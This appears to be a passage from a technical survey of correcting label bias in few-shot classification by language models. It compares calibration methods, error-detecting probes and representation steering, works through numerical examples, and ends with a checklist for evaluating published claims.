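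Across five datasets and four models, the overlap was consistently high for the label probabilities, with or without correction, and much lower for Hidden Calibration. Better thresholds alone couldn't have closed the gap. In OPT-2.7B, more demonstrations reduced the overlap for Hidden Calibration but not for the label probabilities. The extra demonstrations pulled the hidden states within each class closer together. They also moved the class means somewhat closer to each other, but this effect was weaker.

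### Corrections that need fewer labels or none

Hidden Calibration needs labelled examples and access to hidden states, and many users have only one of these or neither.

| Method | Data beyond the demonstrations | Model access |
|---|---|---|
| Domain-context calibration | Unlabelled texts, to supply vocabulary | Label probabilities |
| Batch calibration | A batch of unlabelled queries | Label probabilities |
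| Supervised Calibration | None | Label probabilities |
| kNN Prompting | Labelled texts | Probabilities of all tokens |
| Hidden Calibration | Labelled texts | Hidden states |

Domain-context calibration, described in the first section, estimates the bias from jumbled words. *Batch calibration* uses real queries instead. It averages the label probabilities over a batch and subtracts the average from each query's probabilities:

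$$\text{score}(y) = P(y \mid x) - \bar P(y)$$

If the average probabilities over a batch of restaurant reviews are 0.7 for "positive" and 0.3 for "negative", subtracting them from the dry-fish review's 0.6 and 0.4 gives −0.1 and +0.1, so the answer changes to "negative". Batch calibration beat domain-context calibration by 2 to 4 points on every model in the results table.

The subtraction, like UniBias's label-free search, is correct only if the classes are equally common. Guo and Yuan use batch calibration to locate a bias and don't recommend it as a fix for a deployed system.

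*Calibrate to Discriminate* (Cheng, Wang and colleagues, 2024) also uses unlabelled texts, but puts them in the prompt itself. It places a few after the query, asks the model to label all the texts together, and keeps only the first answer. It then averages the label probabilities over several sets of added texts. On five datasets, this gave Llama 3 8B an F1 score of 0.74 without any labels, compared with 0.63 for an ordinary prompt with ten demonstrations. For Llama 3 70B, the ten demonstrations were slightly better, at 0.80 against 0.77. Each additional set of texts requires another run of the model.

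*Supervised Calibration*, from Gundem, Dong and colleagues (2025), in *Boosting In-Context Learning in LLMs Through the Lens of Classical Supervised Learning*, gets its training data from the demonstrations:

1. Use some of the demonstrations as a shorter prompt and the others as queries with known labels. With four reviews, two might form the prompt and the other two the queries.
2. Repeat with other selections and orders, and record the label probabilities each time.
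3. Compute each label's log-odds $m_c$ against a reference label, and fit a slope and an offset for each:

$$L_c = w_c\, m_c + b_c, \qquad m_c = \log \frac{P(c)}{P(\text{reference})}$$

4. For a new query, average the corrected probabilities over several of the shorter prompts.

The offset shifts the threshold, as older corrections do, and the slope can rescale the model's preference or, if negative, reverse it. Because eight demonstrations are very little data, two constraints limit the fit. One penalises slopes and offsets that give the same query different answers under different short prompts, and the other keeps the result close to the model's original logits.

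Gundem and colleagues tested this on nine datasets and three chat models of about 7 billion parameters, with 4, 8 and 16 demonstrations. Macro-F1 rose by 11.1 points on average over the uncorrected model and was 7.1 points higher than with batch calibration. A version that fitted only the offsets also beat the older corrections, so part of the gain comes from estimating the shift better.

They attribute their most striking result, a rise from 24% to 44% on SST-5 with Qwen2-7B, to a negative slope that reverses the boundary between "negative" and "very negative". The published coefficients don't fit that explanation well. With a slope of −0.19 and an offset of −1.29, the corrected rule prefers "negative" only when the model's own log-odds for "very negative" over "negative" exceed 6.8 nats. In practice, such a rule would nearly always pick "very negative" over "negative", mostly because of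 the offset. However, these coefficients are averages over five runs, and individual runs may differ.

Averaging over short prompts is slow. With eight demonstrations, 256 test examples took 43 seconds with one short prompt per size and 260 seconds with six, compared with about 11 seconds for the older corrections. Because the method uses only label probabilities, it also can't recover information missing from them. In the two-number example, any positive slope gives at most 58% accuracy, and a negative slope does worse than guessing.

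### Nearest neighbours and trained read-outs

*kNN Prompting* (2023) stores the model's next-word distribution over the whole vocabulary for each labelled example, finds the stored distributions closest to the new query's, and takes a vote among their labels. Using the whole vocabulary can help because a complaint might make "disappointing" or "awful" more likely even when the probability of "negative" stays low. On ten datasets, a 13-billion-parameter model scored an average of 82.7 with 32 labelled examples and 84.9 with 128, compared with 77.7 for ordinary in-context learning.

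In Cho, Sakai and colleagues' experiments, kNN Prompting was the strongest alternative to Hidden Calibration on every model except GPT2-XL. They also ran a control that applies the same method to full output distributions instead of hidden states, averaging them by class and picking the nearest average. On Llama 2 13B, the control scored 48.0, compared with 59.5 for hidden states.

They conclude that output probabilities are less informative, but the control doesn't quite show this. The vocabulary has many more tokens than the hidden state has dimensions, so the full set of log-probabilities should determine the hidden state almost entirely. A more likely cause of the gap is the distance measure. Distances between probabilities depend mainly on the few most likely tokens, so a large relative change in an unlikely token's probability barely affects them. The control used only plain probabilities,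 and log-probabilities might narrow the gap for users without access to hidden states.

In-context probing trains a linear classifier on the hidden states instead of using class means. A trained classifier can learn to ignore noisy directions, which a nearest-mean rule can't do. Cho, Sakai and colleagues chose class means because they need no training and few labels, and because success with such a crude rule would be clearer evidence about the hidden states. That is reasonable for an analysis, but they didn't include a trained probe in their comparison, so a user with several hundred labels can't tell from their results which method to choose.

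For images, *TaskVICL* (2026) finds neighbours using a vision-language model's hidden state at the last input position. These neighbours could just be images that the model would label the same way. The study tested this with a second retriever that used only the model's label probabilities, and found that the hidden states held information beyond those probabilities.

### The same labels as demonstrations or training data

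Hidden Calibration usually uses more labelled examples than the ordinary prompt it is compared with. The restaurant prompt contains four labelled reviews, and computing the class means takes 32 more. Those 32 reviews could have been added to the prompt or used to train an ordinary text classifier without a few-shot prompt. A fair test would give each approach the same labelled examples.

Cho, Sakai and colleagues compared the methods on OPT-2.7B and four datasets. They varied the calibration set from 1 to 128 examples per class and put the same number of demonstrations in the ordinary prompt, up to four per class. Hidden Calibration was better even with one example per class and kept improving with more, while the label-probability corrections did not.

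The two methods didn't use strictly equal numbers of labels, because the calibration prompts also contained four demonstrations. With three classes and one example each, Hidden Calibration used at least seven labels and the ordinary prompt used three. Hidden Calibration may have used more than seven, since each calibration prompt seems to have had its own randomly drawn demonstrations, but a user could avoid needing the extra labels by reusing the same few demonstrations. OPT-2.7B is also a small model that did badly with ordinary prompts and scored about the same with eight demonstrations as with four, so it was easy to do better than adding demonstrations.

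Supervised Calibration is the clearest evidence against the first half of the objection, because it uses exactly the same labels as the prompt it improves. Chang's trained calibration also beat putting all the labels in the prompt, which is further evidence against it.

The evidence that Hidden Calibration outperforms a plain classifier is weaker. Without demonstrations, Hidden Calibration is a nearest-mean classifier on the model's representation of each text. Adding four demonstrations per prompt lowered its score from 49.2 to 47.4 on GPT2-XL, but raised it from 49.6 to 59.5 on Llama 2 13B and by 12 to 13 points on the other two Llama models in the table. On these larger models, the demonstrations therefore provide a benefit that the labelled calibration set can't provide by itself.

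*TaskVICL* compared two ways of using the same retrieved neighbours. A majority vote among their labels averaged 81.1 on five image datasets, and putting them in the prompt as demonstrations scored 2.3 points more. That is a small gain, given that the vote doesn't need the model to generate an answer. *The Alchemy of Thought* (2026) makes the equivalent comparison for text, giving a nearest-neighbour classifier, logistic regression and three prompted language models the same ten examples for each prediction.

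None of these studies compares Hidden Calibration with a classifier trained on ordinary sentence embeddings from the same labels. Such a classifier is the first alternative to try for someone with 50 or more labelled texts, because it takes little compute and doesn't depend on a prompt.

### Choosing the layer and the number of labels

Hidden Calibration uses the last layer and was evaluated only with that layer. The last layer is a sensible default, but Liu's experiment with wrong demonstrations suggests that it will sometimes be a poor choice, since the correct label was easiest to decode from earlier layers. One run of the model produces the hidden states of all layers, so trying several takes almost no extra computation.

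It is hard to choose between layers with few labels. On 32 held-out reviews, an accuracy of 80% has a standard error of 7 points, so it's safer to compare the last layer with only one or two from the middle, and to switch from the last layer only if another does much better.

Sixteen labels per class seem to be enough when the classes are well separated. In the two-number example, means estimated from 16 reviews per class would typically give about 97% accuracy, close to the 98% from the true means. Real hidden states have thousands of dimensions, and small errors in the estimated means add up across them, so more labels should help most when the classes are close together.

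### Changing the demonstrations after fitting

The class means belong to a particular kind of prompt. Cho, Sakai and colleagues fitted means with one number of demonstrations and used them with another, on OPT-2.7B and five datasets. These are the average gains over the uncorrected model, in macro-F1 points:

| Demonstrations when fitting | Demonstrations in use | Gain |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 26.4 |
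| 4 | 1 | 20.7 |
| 0 | 1 | 15.7 |
| 4 | 4 | 34.6 |
| 1 | 4 | 18.1 |

Class means fitted with one demonstration lose about half their gain when used on prompts with four. Class means fitted with four demonstrations transfer better, probably because the hidden states of each class are more tightly grouped.

Transfer between tasks is weaker still, even when the labels are the same. Swapping the means for restaurant and laptop reviews gave gains of 21 and 29 points, more than half of the 37 to 39 points gained with properly fitted means. Swaps between these reviews, financial news and tweets had effects ranging from a loss of 4 points to a gain of 10. A user who moves from restaurant reviews to hotel reviews will therefore probably need to refit the means.

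The effect of order is less certain. Cho, Sakai and colleagues tested Llama 2 6.9B on film reviews with all 24 orders of four demonstrations, several label counts and seven templates. Hidden Calibration's accuracy stayed high and varied little. But they don't make clear whether they refitted the means for each variation, which a user who reorders the prompt in a running system wouldn't do.

In the two-number example, suppose that ending the prompt with a positive review instead of a negative one adds 0.6 to *y* for every query. Means fitted with the negative review last would put the boundary at 2. With the positive review last, a typical complaint would have a *y* of 1.6 instead of 1, and accuracy would fall from 98% to 89%. Fitting on an equal mix of both orders would move the boundary to 2.3 and give about 96% accuracy in either order. The calibration prompts should therefore vary in the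 same ways as the prompts in use. This also helps a system that picks new demonstrations for every query.

### Distances as a measure of confidence

A user may also want to know how far to trust each answer. Hidden Calibration's scores are negative distances, and turning them into probabilities with a softmax doesn't work well. In the two-number example, a review at (1, 2.2) is 0.8 from the positive mean and 1.2 from the negative one, so the softmax gives "positive" a probability of 0.60. For a review at (4, 2.2), it gives 0.53. The correct probability is 0.83 for both, because *x* is unrelated to the class.

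Squared distances fix part of the problem. The difference between them is 0.8 for both reviews, so *x* no longer matters. Multiplying this difference by the right constant, 2 here, gives the correct log-odds of 1.6. In a real model that constant is unknown and has to be estimated from labelled examples that weren't used to compute the means. Cho, Sakai and colleagues report only accuracy and macro-F1, so it is still unclear whether the distances in real hidden states make good confidence scores.

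*Expected calibration error*, the usual measure of confidence calibration, could miss a failure here because it doesn't measure how well confidence separates right answers from wrong ones. It groups predictions by confidence and averages the gap between confidence and accuracy across the groups. Suppose two classifiers each give half their answers at confidence 0.6 and half at 0.8. The first is right 70% of the time in both groups. The second is right 50% of the time in the lower group and 90% in the higher. Both have an accuracy of 70% and a calibration error of 0.1, but only the second classifier's confidence helps identify which answers are wrong. Its AUROC is 0.74, which is fairly useful, while the first classifier's is 0.5, no better than chance.

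Cheng and colleagues found that ordinary few-shot prompts behave like the first classifier. They tested five Llama chat models with 7 to 70 billion parameters, using zero and ten demonstrations. Accuracy was similar at high and low confidence, and in some cases the less confident answers were right more often. Label probabilities are therefore a weak baseline for such models. A score based on distances should also rank right answers above wrong ones on held-out queries before anyone relies on it.

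## Checking that a probe or a correction does what it claims

An error detector can reach a respectable AUROC without any information about the individual input. This happens when a model with a label bias makes more mistakes with one answer than with the other. Take an invented test set of 50 positive and 50 negative reviews, of which the model labels 48 and 30 correctly:

| Model's answer | Right | Wrong | Error rate |
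|---|---|---|---|
| "positive" | 48 | 20 | 29% |
| "negative" | 30 | 2 | 6% |

Accuracy is 78%. Suppose a detector treats every "positive" answer as suspect and every "negative" answer as safe. There are 22 × 78 = 1,716 pairs of a wrong and a right answer. The detector ranks the wrong one as more suspect in 20 × 30 = 600 of them, and gives both the same score in 20 × 48 + 2 × 30 = 1,020. Ties count as half, so

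$$\text{AUROC} = \frac{600 + 1020/2}{1716} \approx 0.65$$

A probe can easily learn this rule, because the last layer's hidden state determines the model's answer.

The remedy is to compute AUROC within each predicted label, so that wrong "positive" answers compete only with right "positive" answers. For a suspicion score *s* and a predicted label $\hat y$,

$$\text{AUROC}_{\hat y} = P\big(s_{\text{wrong}} > s_{\text{right}} \mid \text{both answers are } \hat y\big)$$

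with ties again counting as half. The label-only detector gives every answer in a group the same score, so it gets 0.5 in both groups. Medical statisticians do the same with patient characteristics, and *Impact of Methodological Assumptions and Covariates on the Cutoff Estimation* gives the general formula.

The confound can also inflate the AUROC of a detector that works. If a detector has an AUROC of 0.60 within each label and also ranks every "positive" answer as more suspect than every "negative" one, its overall AUROC is 0.71. The AUROC within a label is less precise when that group contains few errors. Only two "negative" answers are wrong here, so the AUROC of a useless score would have a standard error of about 0.21 in that group, compared with 0.08 among the "positive" answers.

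Correcting the label bias also changes the detector's AUROC. If a correction moves the cut-off so that the model gets 39 reviews of each class right, accuracy is still 78%, but the label-only detector's AUROC falls from 0.65 to 0.5. *A Call to Reflect on Evaluation Practices for Failure Detection* (2022), on image classifiers, warns about comparing detectors on different sets of failures. A detector's AUROCs before and after a correction are therefore not directly comparable.

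### Control tasks

A probe may also score well because it has memorised something about its inputs. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, test for this by training the same kind of probe on random labels. Their original task was to identify parts of speech from the hidden states of ELMo, an early language model. In the *control task*, each word gets a random part of speech and keeps it wherever it occurs, so a probe can succeed only by memorising words. *Selectivity* is the accuracy on the real task minus the accuracy on the control task:

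| Probe | Real task | Control task | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2 | 71.2 | 26.0 |
| Neural network, 1,000 hidden units | 97.3 | 92.8 | 4.5 |
| Neural network, 10 hidden units | 97.2 | 80.6 | 16.6 |

The large network is much better at memorising but no better at the real task, so its 97.3% accuracy is weaker evidence about what ELMo encodes. Ranking layers by selectivity instead of accuracy can also change which one looks best. A linear probe was 0.6 points more accurate on ELMo's first layer than on its second, but 5.4 points less selective.

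This control doesn't transfer directly to few-shot classification, because reviews, unlike words, don't normally recur between training and test texts. If every review gets its own random label, even a powerful probe will be near chance on new reviews. Shuffling labels this way can still reveal duplicates across the training and test data, but to reveal a shortcut, the control has to preserve something that recurs, such as the model's answer.

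In *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers*, Mehrafarin and Konstas (2026) use a control that is easy to adapt. They copied hidden states from a model's written reasoning into a prompt that asked for the answer directly, and trained probes to predict which copies would produce the right answer. Success varied with a state's position in the reasoning, so a probe could do well by recognising the position alone. Their control shuffles the success labels among states at the same position, which keeps each position's success rate but breaks any other link between the hidden state and success. On Llama 3.1 8B, the real probes averaged an AUROC of 0.84 over 25 tasks, and the control probes averaged 0.55.

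The equivalent control for error prediction shuffles the right and wrong marks among answers with the same predicted label, separately in each part of the data. In the review example, a control probe that learns the two error rates would reach about 0.65, so a real probe that reaches 0.71 would have a selectivity of only 0.06.

*Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) criticises selectivity on the grounds that the best solution to Hewitt and Liang's control task is pure memorisation, which makes the task unlike a real language task. In *Probing via Prompting* (2022), a prompt-based probe reached 74.48% on a control task, which would make it the least selective method in the study, although the study's other evidence suggested the opposite. Low selectivity therefore justifies investigating a probe further, but not dismissing it.

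Another option is to remove the confound before fitting the probe. *Code Correctness Is Linearly Decodable from LLM Hidden States Before Generation* (2026) does this for prompt length, which by itself predicted whether a model's code would pass its tests. It regresses each dimension of the hidden state on prompt length, using only training data, and uses the residuals as the probe's input. To remove the predicted label, one would subtract from each hidden state the average hidden state of training answers with that label. This removes only linear traces of the label, so the AUROC within each label is still worth computing.

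### Splitting by query and by demonstration set

The recipe for correctness probes used separate data for fitting, layer choice and testing, because the best layer often depends partly on luck. In the recall task of Ravulapalli and colleagues, the best layer changed between random seeds on 10 of 16 models. Mehrafarin and Konstas also use separate data to choose the strength of the penalty on the probe's weights. They keep all hidden states from one question in the same split, because states from one chain of reasoning resemble each other.

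Few-shot prompts also need a split by demonstration set, because the hidden state depends on the demonstrations as well as the query. If half of the sets give 90% accuracy and the other half 50%, a detector that uses only the identity of the demonstration set gets an AUROC of 0.74. When the same sets appear in training and testing, a probe can learn each set's accuracy and will then fail on new demonstrations.

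The solution is to hold out some queries and some demonstration sets, and test only on prompts where both are new. With 500 queries and 20 sets, holding out a quarter of each leaves 125 × 5 = 625 test prompts. These come from only five sets, so confidence intervals should be computed by resampling whole sets and whole queries. Resampling individual prompts would make the intervals too narrow. Ravulapalli and colleagues similarly resampled models, because they wanted to generalise to new models.

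### Baselines without hidden states

A probe can beat weak baselines and still add little to other predictors. In *Confidence Without Cause* (2026), a study of language models that rely on shortcuts in physics questions, a hidden-state probe beat a classifier based on word frequencies by 0.11 in AUROC. But when the study added hidden states to a model that already combined the other predictors, AUROC rose from 0.705 to 0.772, and the interval for the gain (−0.001 to 0.137) just includes zero. Entropy alone was one of the probe's strongest competitors. *Effectiveness of Hidden-State Probes for Localizing Reasoning Failures* (2026) found that a rule based on length did better than two probes in all 20 runs.

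For few-shot classification, a fair baseline would be a small regression on the entropy, the predicted label and the prompt length, fitted on the same labelled examples as the probe. Raw entropy alone is too easy to beat, because the probe can also learn from those examples which label the model overuses. The hidden state adds useful information if including it in the regression improves predictions on new prompts. An advantage over confidence that mostly persists when the prompts change, as the signed score's did, is better evidence than a larger advantage on a single prompt format.

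### Measures of label bias and order sensitivity

Accuracy alone can't show whether a correction removed a label bias. *Beyond Performance* proposes two direct measures. The first uses the model's probabilities:

$$\text{BiasScore} = \frac{1}{2}\sum_{y \in Y}\left|\hat p(y) - \frac{1}{|Y|}\right|$$

Here *Y* is the set of labels and $\hat p(y)$ is the average probability of label *y*. The average is taken within each true class first and then across classes, so that an unequal mix of test examples doesn't count as bias. The second measure is the relative standard deviation (RSD) of accuracy across classes:

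$$\text{RSD} = \frac{1}{acc}\sqrt{\frac{1}{|Y|}\sum_{i=1}^{|Y|}(acc_i - acc)^2}$$

In the review example, the class accuracies are 0.96 and 0.60 and the overall accuracy is 0.78, so the RSD is 0.18/0.78, or about 0.23. After the correction, each class has 39 right answers and the RSD is zero, although the overall accuracy hasn't changed.

A model can have a low BiasScore and a high RSD. If it gives "positive" a probability of 0.55 on every review, its BiasScore is only 0.05, but its RSD is 1, because it gets every positive review right and every negative one wrong. In *Beyond Performance*, choosing the demonstration set with the lowest BiasScore for each task gave Llama-2 7B an average RSD of 0.76, slightly above the 0.69 for an average set. Instruction tuning lowered the RSD but often raised the BiasScore.

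The examples used to measure bias must also be separate from those used to correct it. Contextual calibration makes the average probabilities equal on its own content-free inputs, so a BiasScore computed on those inputs would be zero even if the model were still biased on real reviews.

Neither measure shows which label the model favours, and this can hide majority-label bias. *Beyond Performance* varied the label balance in prompts with eight demonstrations on 197 two-label tasks, making each label the more frequent one in turn. Average bias rose noticeably only when at least seven demonstrations had the same label. Averaging could partly explain why this seems to contradict the strong majority-label effects in other studies. Suppose that with a balanced prompt, a model's accuracy is 20 points higher on positive reviews than on negative ones, and that a majority label shifts this gap by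 15 points. The gap becomes 35 points with mostly positive demonstrations and 5 points with mostly negative ones. Its average size is still 20 points, so the unsigned measure doesn't change.

With two labels, the *recall gap* avoids this problem. It is the accuracy on positive inputs minus the accuracy on negative inputs, with its sign, and researchers should give it separately for each label balance. Order sensitivity needs its own measure, such as the chance that two random orders of the demonstrations lead to different answers for the same query. These three useless classifiers have the same accuracy on a balanced test set, if the orders end with each label equally often:

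| Classifier | Accuracy | Recall gap | Disagreement between orders |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always answers "positive" | 50% | 100 points | 0 |
| Always repeats the last label | 50% | 0 | 0.5 |
| Gives each review a fixed random label | 50% | about 0 | 0 |

A correction can improve one number by making another worse, as in the ablation that raised Qwen's average margin but restored its recency bias.

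### When the test set matches the demonstrations

The label balance of the test set can reward a biased model. Suppose a prompt has six positive and two negative demonstrations, and the majority label makes the model right on 96% of positive reviews but only 60% of negative ones. A correction changes both figures to 80%. The effect on accuracy depends on the test set:

| Test set | Before correction | After correction |
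|---|---|---|
| 75% positive, like the demonstrations | 87% | 80% |
| 50% positive | 78% | 80% |
| 25% positive | 69% | 80% |

On the test set that matches the demonstrations, the correction seems to lower accuracy by 7 points. A test set can easily match the demonstrations if someone draws both at random from the same unbalanced dataset. If new reviews are 75% positive, the higher accuracy without the correction is a real benefit, but it will disappear when that proportion changes.

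When the prompt and the test set are both balanced, no label has a majority for the model to follow, so majority-label bias can't appear and it's impossible to test whether a correction removes it. The demonstrations should therefore favor one label in some prompts and the other label in others, while the test set stays the same.

### Changing the prompt and the components

Swapping the label words shows whether a correction removes the bias towards a word or only cancels the total bias of one prompt. Suppose a model has a bias of 0.3 nats towards "foo", and a majority of "foo" demonstrations adds another 0.2. Subtracting 0.5 from "foo" removes the total bias. After the two words trade places in the demonstrations, the majority label is "bar", so the uncorrected bias towards "foo" is 0.3 − 0.2 = 0.1 nats. The same correction now produces a bias of 0.4 towards "bar". Refitting the correction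 for the new prompt would fix this, so a paper has to report whether it refitted the correction after each label swap or permutation of the demonstrations.

Corrections, like tracing, need to be compared with random heads, and random directions should have the same length as the chosen one. It also helps to include an intervention that should do nothing and one that should almost certainly work. In one set of experiments by Ravulapalli and colleagues, an empty intervention changed no answers. In another, adding the difference between the two answers' output-matrix rows at the last layer repaired 99% to 100% of errors. If the second check had failed, the code would probably have contained a mistake.

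Random directions are a weak comparison for steering. In a hidden state with 2,048 dimensions, a random direction typically has a cosine of about 0.02 with any given direction, including the one that separates the label logits. A vector that just favours one label will therefore easily beat random vectors. The comparison should also include adding a constant directly to that label's logit, which changes only the model's preference for that label.

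### Steering that flipped the label

Yuan and Vlachos (2026), in *Evaluating the Semantic Specificity of Representation Steering in Language Models*, made this comparison in August 2026 for an apparently perfect repair. Their models had to decide whether a statement follows from a premise ("entailment") or conflicts with it ("contradiction"). The dataset has four kinds of items, built from templates:

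| Premise | Statement | Correct label | Accuracy of Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alice is a friend of Bob. | Bob is a friend of Alice. | entailment | 99.7% |
| A is taller than B, and B than C. | A is taller than C. | entailment | 100% |
| Alice is married to Bob. | Alice is married to Alice. | contradiction | 0% |
| A is next to B, and B is next to C. | A is next to C. | contradiction | 0% |

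The model answered "entailment" almost every time. It was still 69.6% accurate overall, because about 70% of the items were entailments. The last kind of item is also questionable, since three people around a small table can all be next to each other. The premise neither entails nor contradicts the statement.

To repair the model, Yuan and Vlachos averaged the hidden states of successful cases and of failed cases at layer 13 of 16. They normalised the difference between the two averages, multiplied it by 1.5, and added it to the hidden states while the model wrote its answer. When they applied this only to the contradiction items, accuracy on those items rose to 100%. But a program that always printed "contradiction" would also have scored 100%, because they had selected only items for which that answer was right.

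The paper's main diagnostic, *Cross-Rule Transfer*, applies the same vector to kinds of items the model already handles well. If the vector repairs the model's reasoning, those answers should not change. On 500 entailment items, accuracy fell from 99.6% to 40.4%, and the number of false "contradiction" answers rose from 2 to 298. A vector built by a different method, principal component analysis, lowered accuracy to 44.2%. Accuracy also fell on selected MNLI items, from at least 95% to 35.4%.

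They ran several further tests:

| Test | Result |
|---|---|
| Add a constant of 3.0 to the label's logit instead | Same accuracy as steering on three other reasoning benchmarks |
| Steer only the token that names the label | All of the improvement on contradictions |
| Steer only the reasoning before the label | None of the improvement |
| Use random or orthogonal vectors of equal length | No change in the answers |
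| Build the vector from shuffled success marks | Every contradiction item still flips to "contradiction" |
| Steer at layer 2 | Accuracy rises from 63.4% to 78.9%, but 3,465 right answers become wrong |
| Map Llama's vector into Qwen-3.5-9B | Accuracy rises from 6.2% to 96.6% |

Accuracy can stay the same even when steering changes every answer. On one of the three benchmarks, which covers family relationships, Llama's accuracy was 50% both before and after steering, but all 100 answers had changed from "entailment" to "contradiction". Steering corrected 50 answers and made the other 50 wrong.

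Yuan and Vlachos conclude that late-layer steering acted mainly on the model's label preference and did not repair its reasoning. The evidence is convincing for Llama at this steering strength, especially the effect of steering the label token alone. The identical benchmark scores are weaker evidence than they seem, because any two methods that force the same label on every item have the same accuracy.

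Parts of the study are inconsistent. The paper states that no steering strength fixes the contradiction items without damaging the entailment items, but its test of different strengths lists 100% accuracy from 0.25 to 1.0 and a collapse only at 1.5. If those figures cover both classes, weaker steering would have corrected the bias, since the model must already have ranked the items correctly and needed only a different cut-off. The paper also describes the success and failure groups behind the steering vector in two ways. In one, the successes are mostly entailment items and the failures are contradiction items, all of them answered "entailment", so the difference between the groups couldn't isolate the output label. In the other, both groups contain contradiction items and differ in the model's answer, which fits the results better. But shuffling the success marks between those two groups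 should mostly cancel the label direction, so it is hard to explain why the shuffled vector also worked.

A pure label preference doesn't explain the result for DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen3-8B either. Before steering, almost all its answers to the family-relationship questions were invalidly formatted. After steering, it used both labels and got all 100 right, while a model forced to always give the same label would have got 50. Yuan and Vlachos attribute the gain to the format, but a better format can't by itself explain why the labels were correct.

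They acknowledge one important missing check. They did not measure how closely the steering vector *v* lines up with the output matrix's label direction:

$$\cos(v, \Delta E) = \frac{v \cdot \Delta E}{\|v\|\,\|\Delta E\|}, \qquad \Delta E = E_{\text{contradiction}} - E_{\text{entailment}}$$

They also left a layer-by-layer logit-lens analysis for future work. Both checks are easy on open-weight models. A cosine near 1 would mean the vector directly raises one label's logit relative to the other's. A low cosine wouldn't rule out a label preference, because layers after 13 could still turn the vector into one. A more complete test would measure how much steering changes the final margin between the labels on each input. If the change is about the same for entailments and contradictions, steering has only moved the cut-off between the labels.

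Moving the cut-off is a legitimate result for a method that claims to correct label bias, but the method has to be compared with output-level corrections such as contextual calibration. A claim that steering improves reasoning needs evidence that the model separates the classes better than before.

### A checklist for published claims

The first four steps often require only a paper's figures, while the later steps may require its code or new experiments. Steps 3 to 5 apply to error detectors, and steps 6 to 9 apply to corrections.

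1. Find the accuracy for each class and the label balance of the test set. Compare the overall accuracy with that of always giving the most common label.
2. Check that fitting, choosing the layer or settings, and testing used separate data. For a probe on few-shot prompts, the test should combine new queries with new demonstration sets.
3. Look for the AUROC within each predicted label, along with the number of errors in each group. If a paper gives only the overall AUROC, use the counts of right and wrong answers to calculate what the predicted label alone would achieve.
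4. Compare the detector with entropy and confidence, fitted on the same examples, and with simple features such as length.
5. Train a control probe on right and wrong marks shuffled within each predicted label. Subtract its AUROC from the real probe's.
6. Measure accuracy, the recall gap and disagreement between orders separately, before and after the correction, on examples that the correction didn't use.
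7. Swap the label words, permute the demonstrations, and make each label the majority in turn. Note whether the correction was refitted each time.
8. Compare the correction with random components from the same layers or random directions of equal length, and with a constant added to the label logits.
9. Apply the correction to inputs that the model already labels correctly, with both labels among the right answers, and count the new errors for each label.
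10. Give every method the same number of labelled examples, including those in the prompt.
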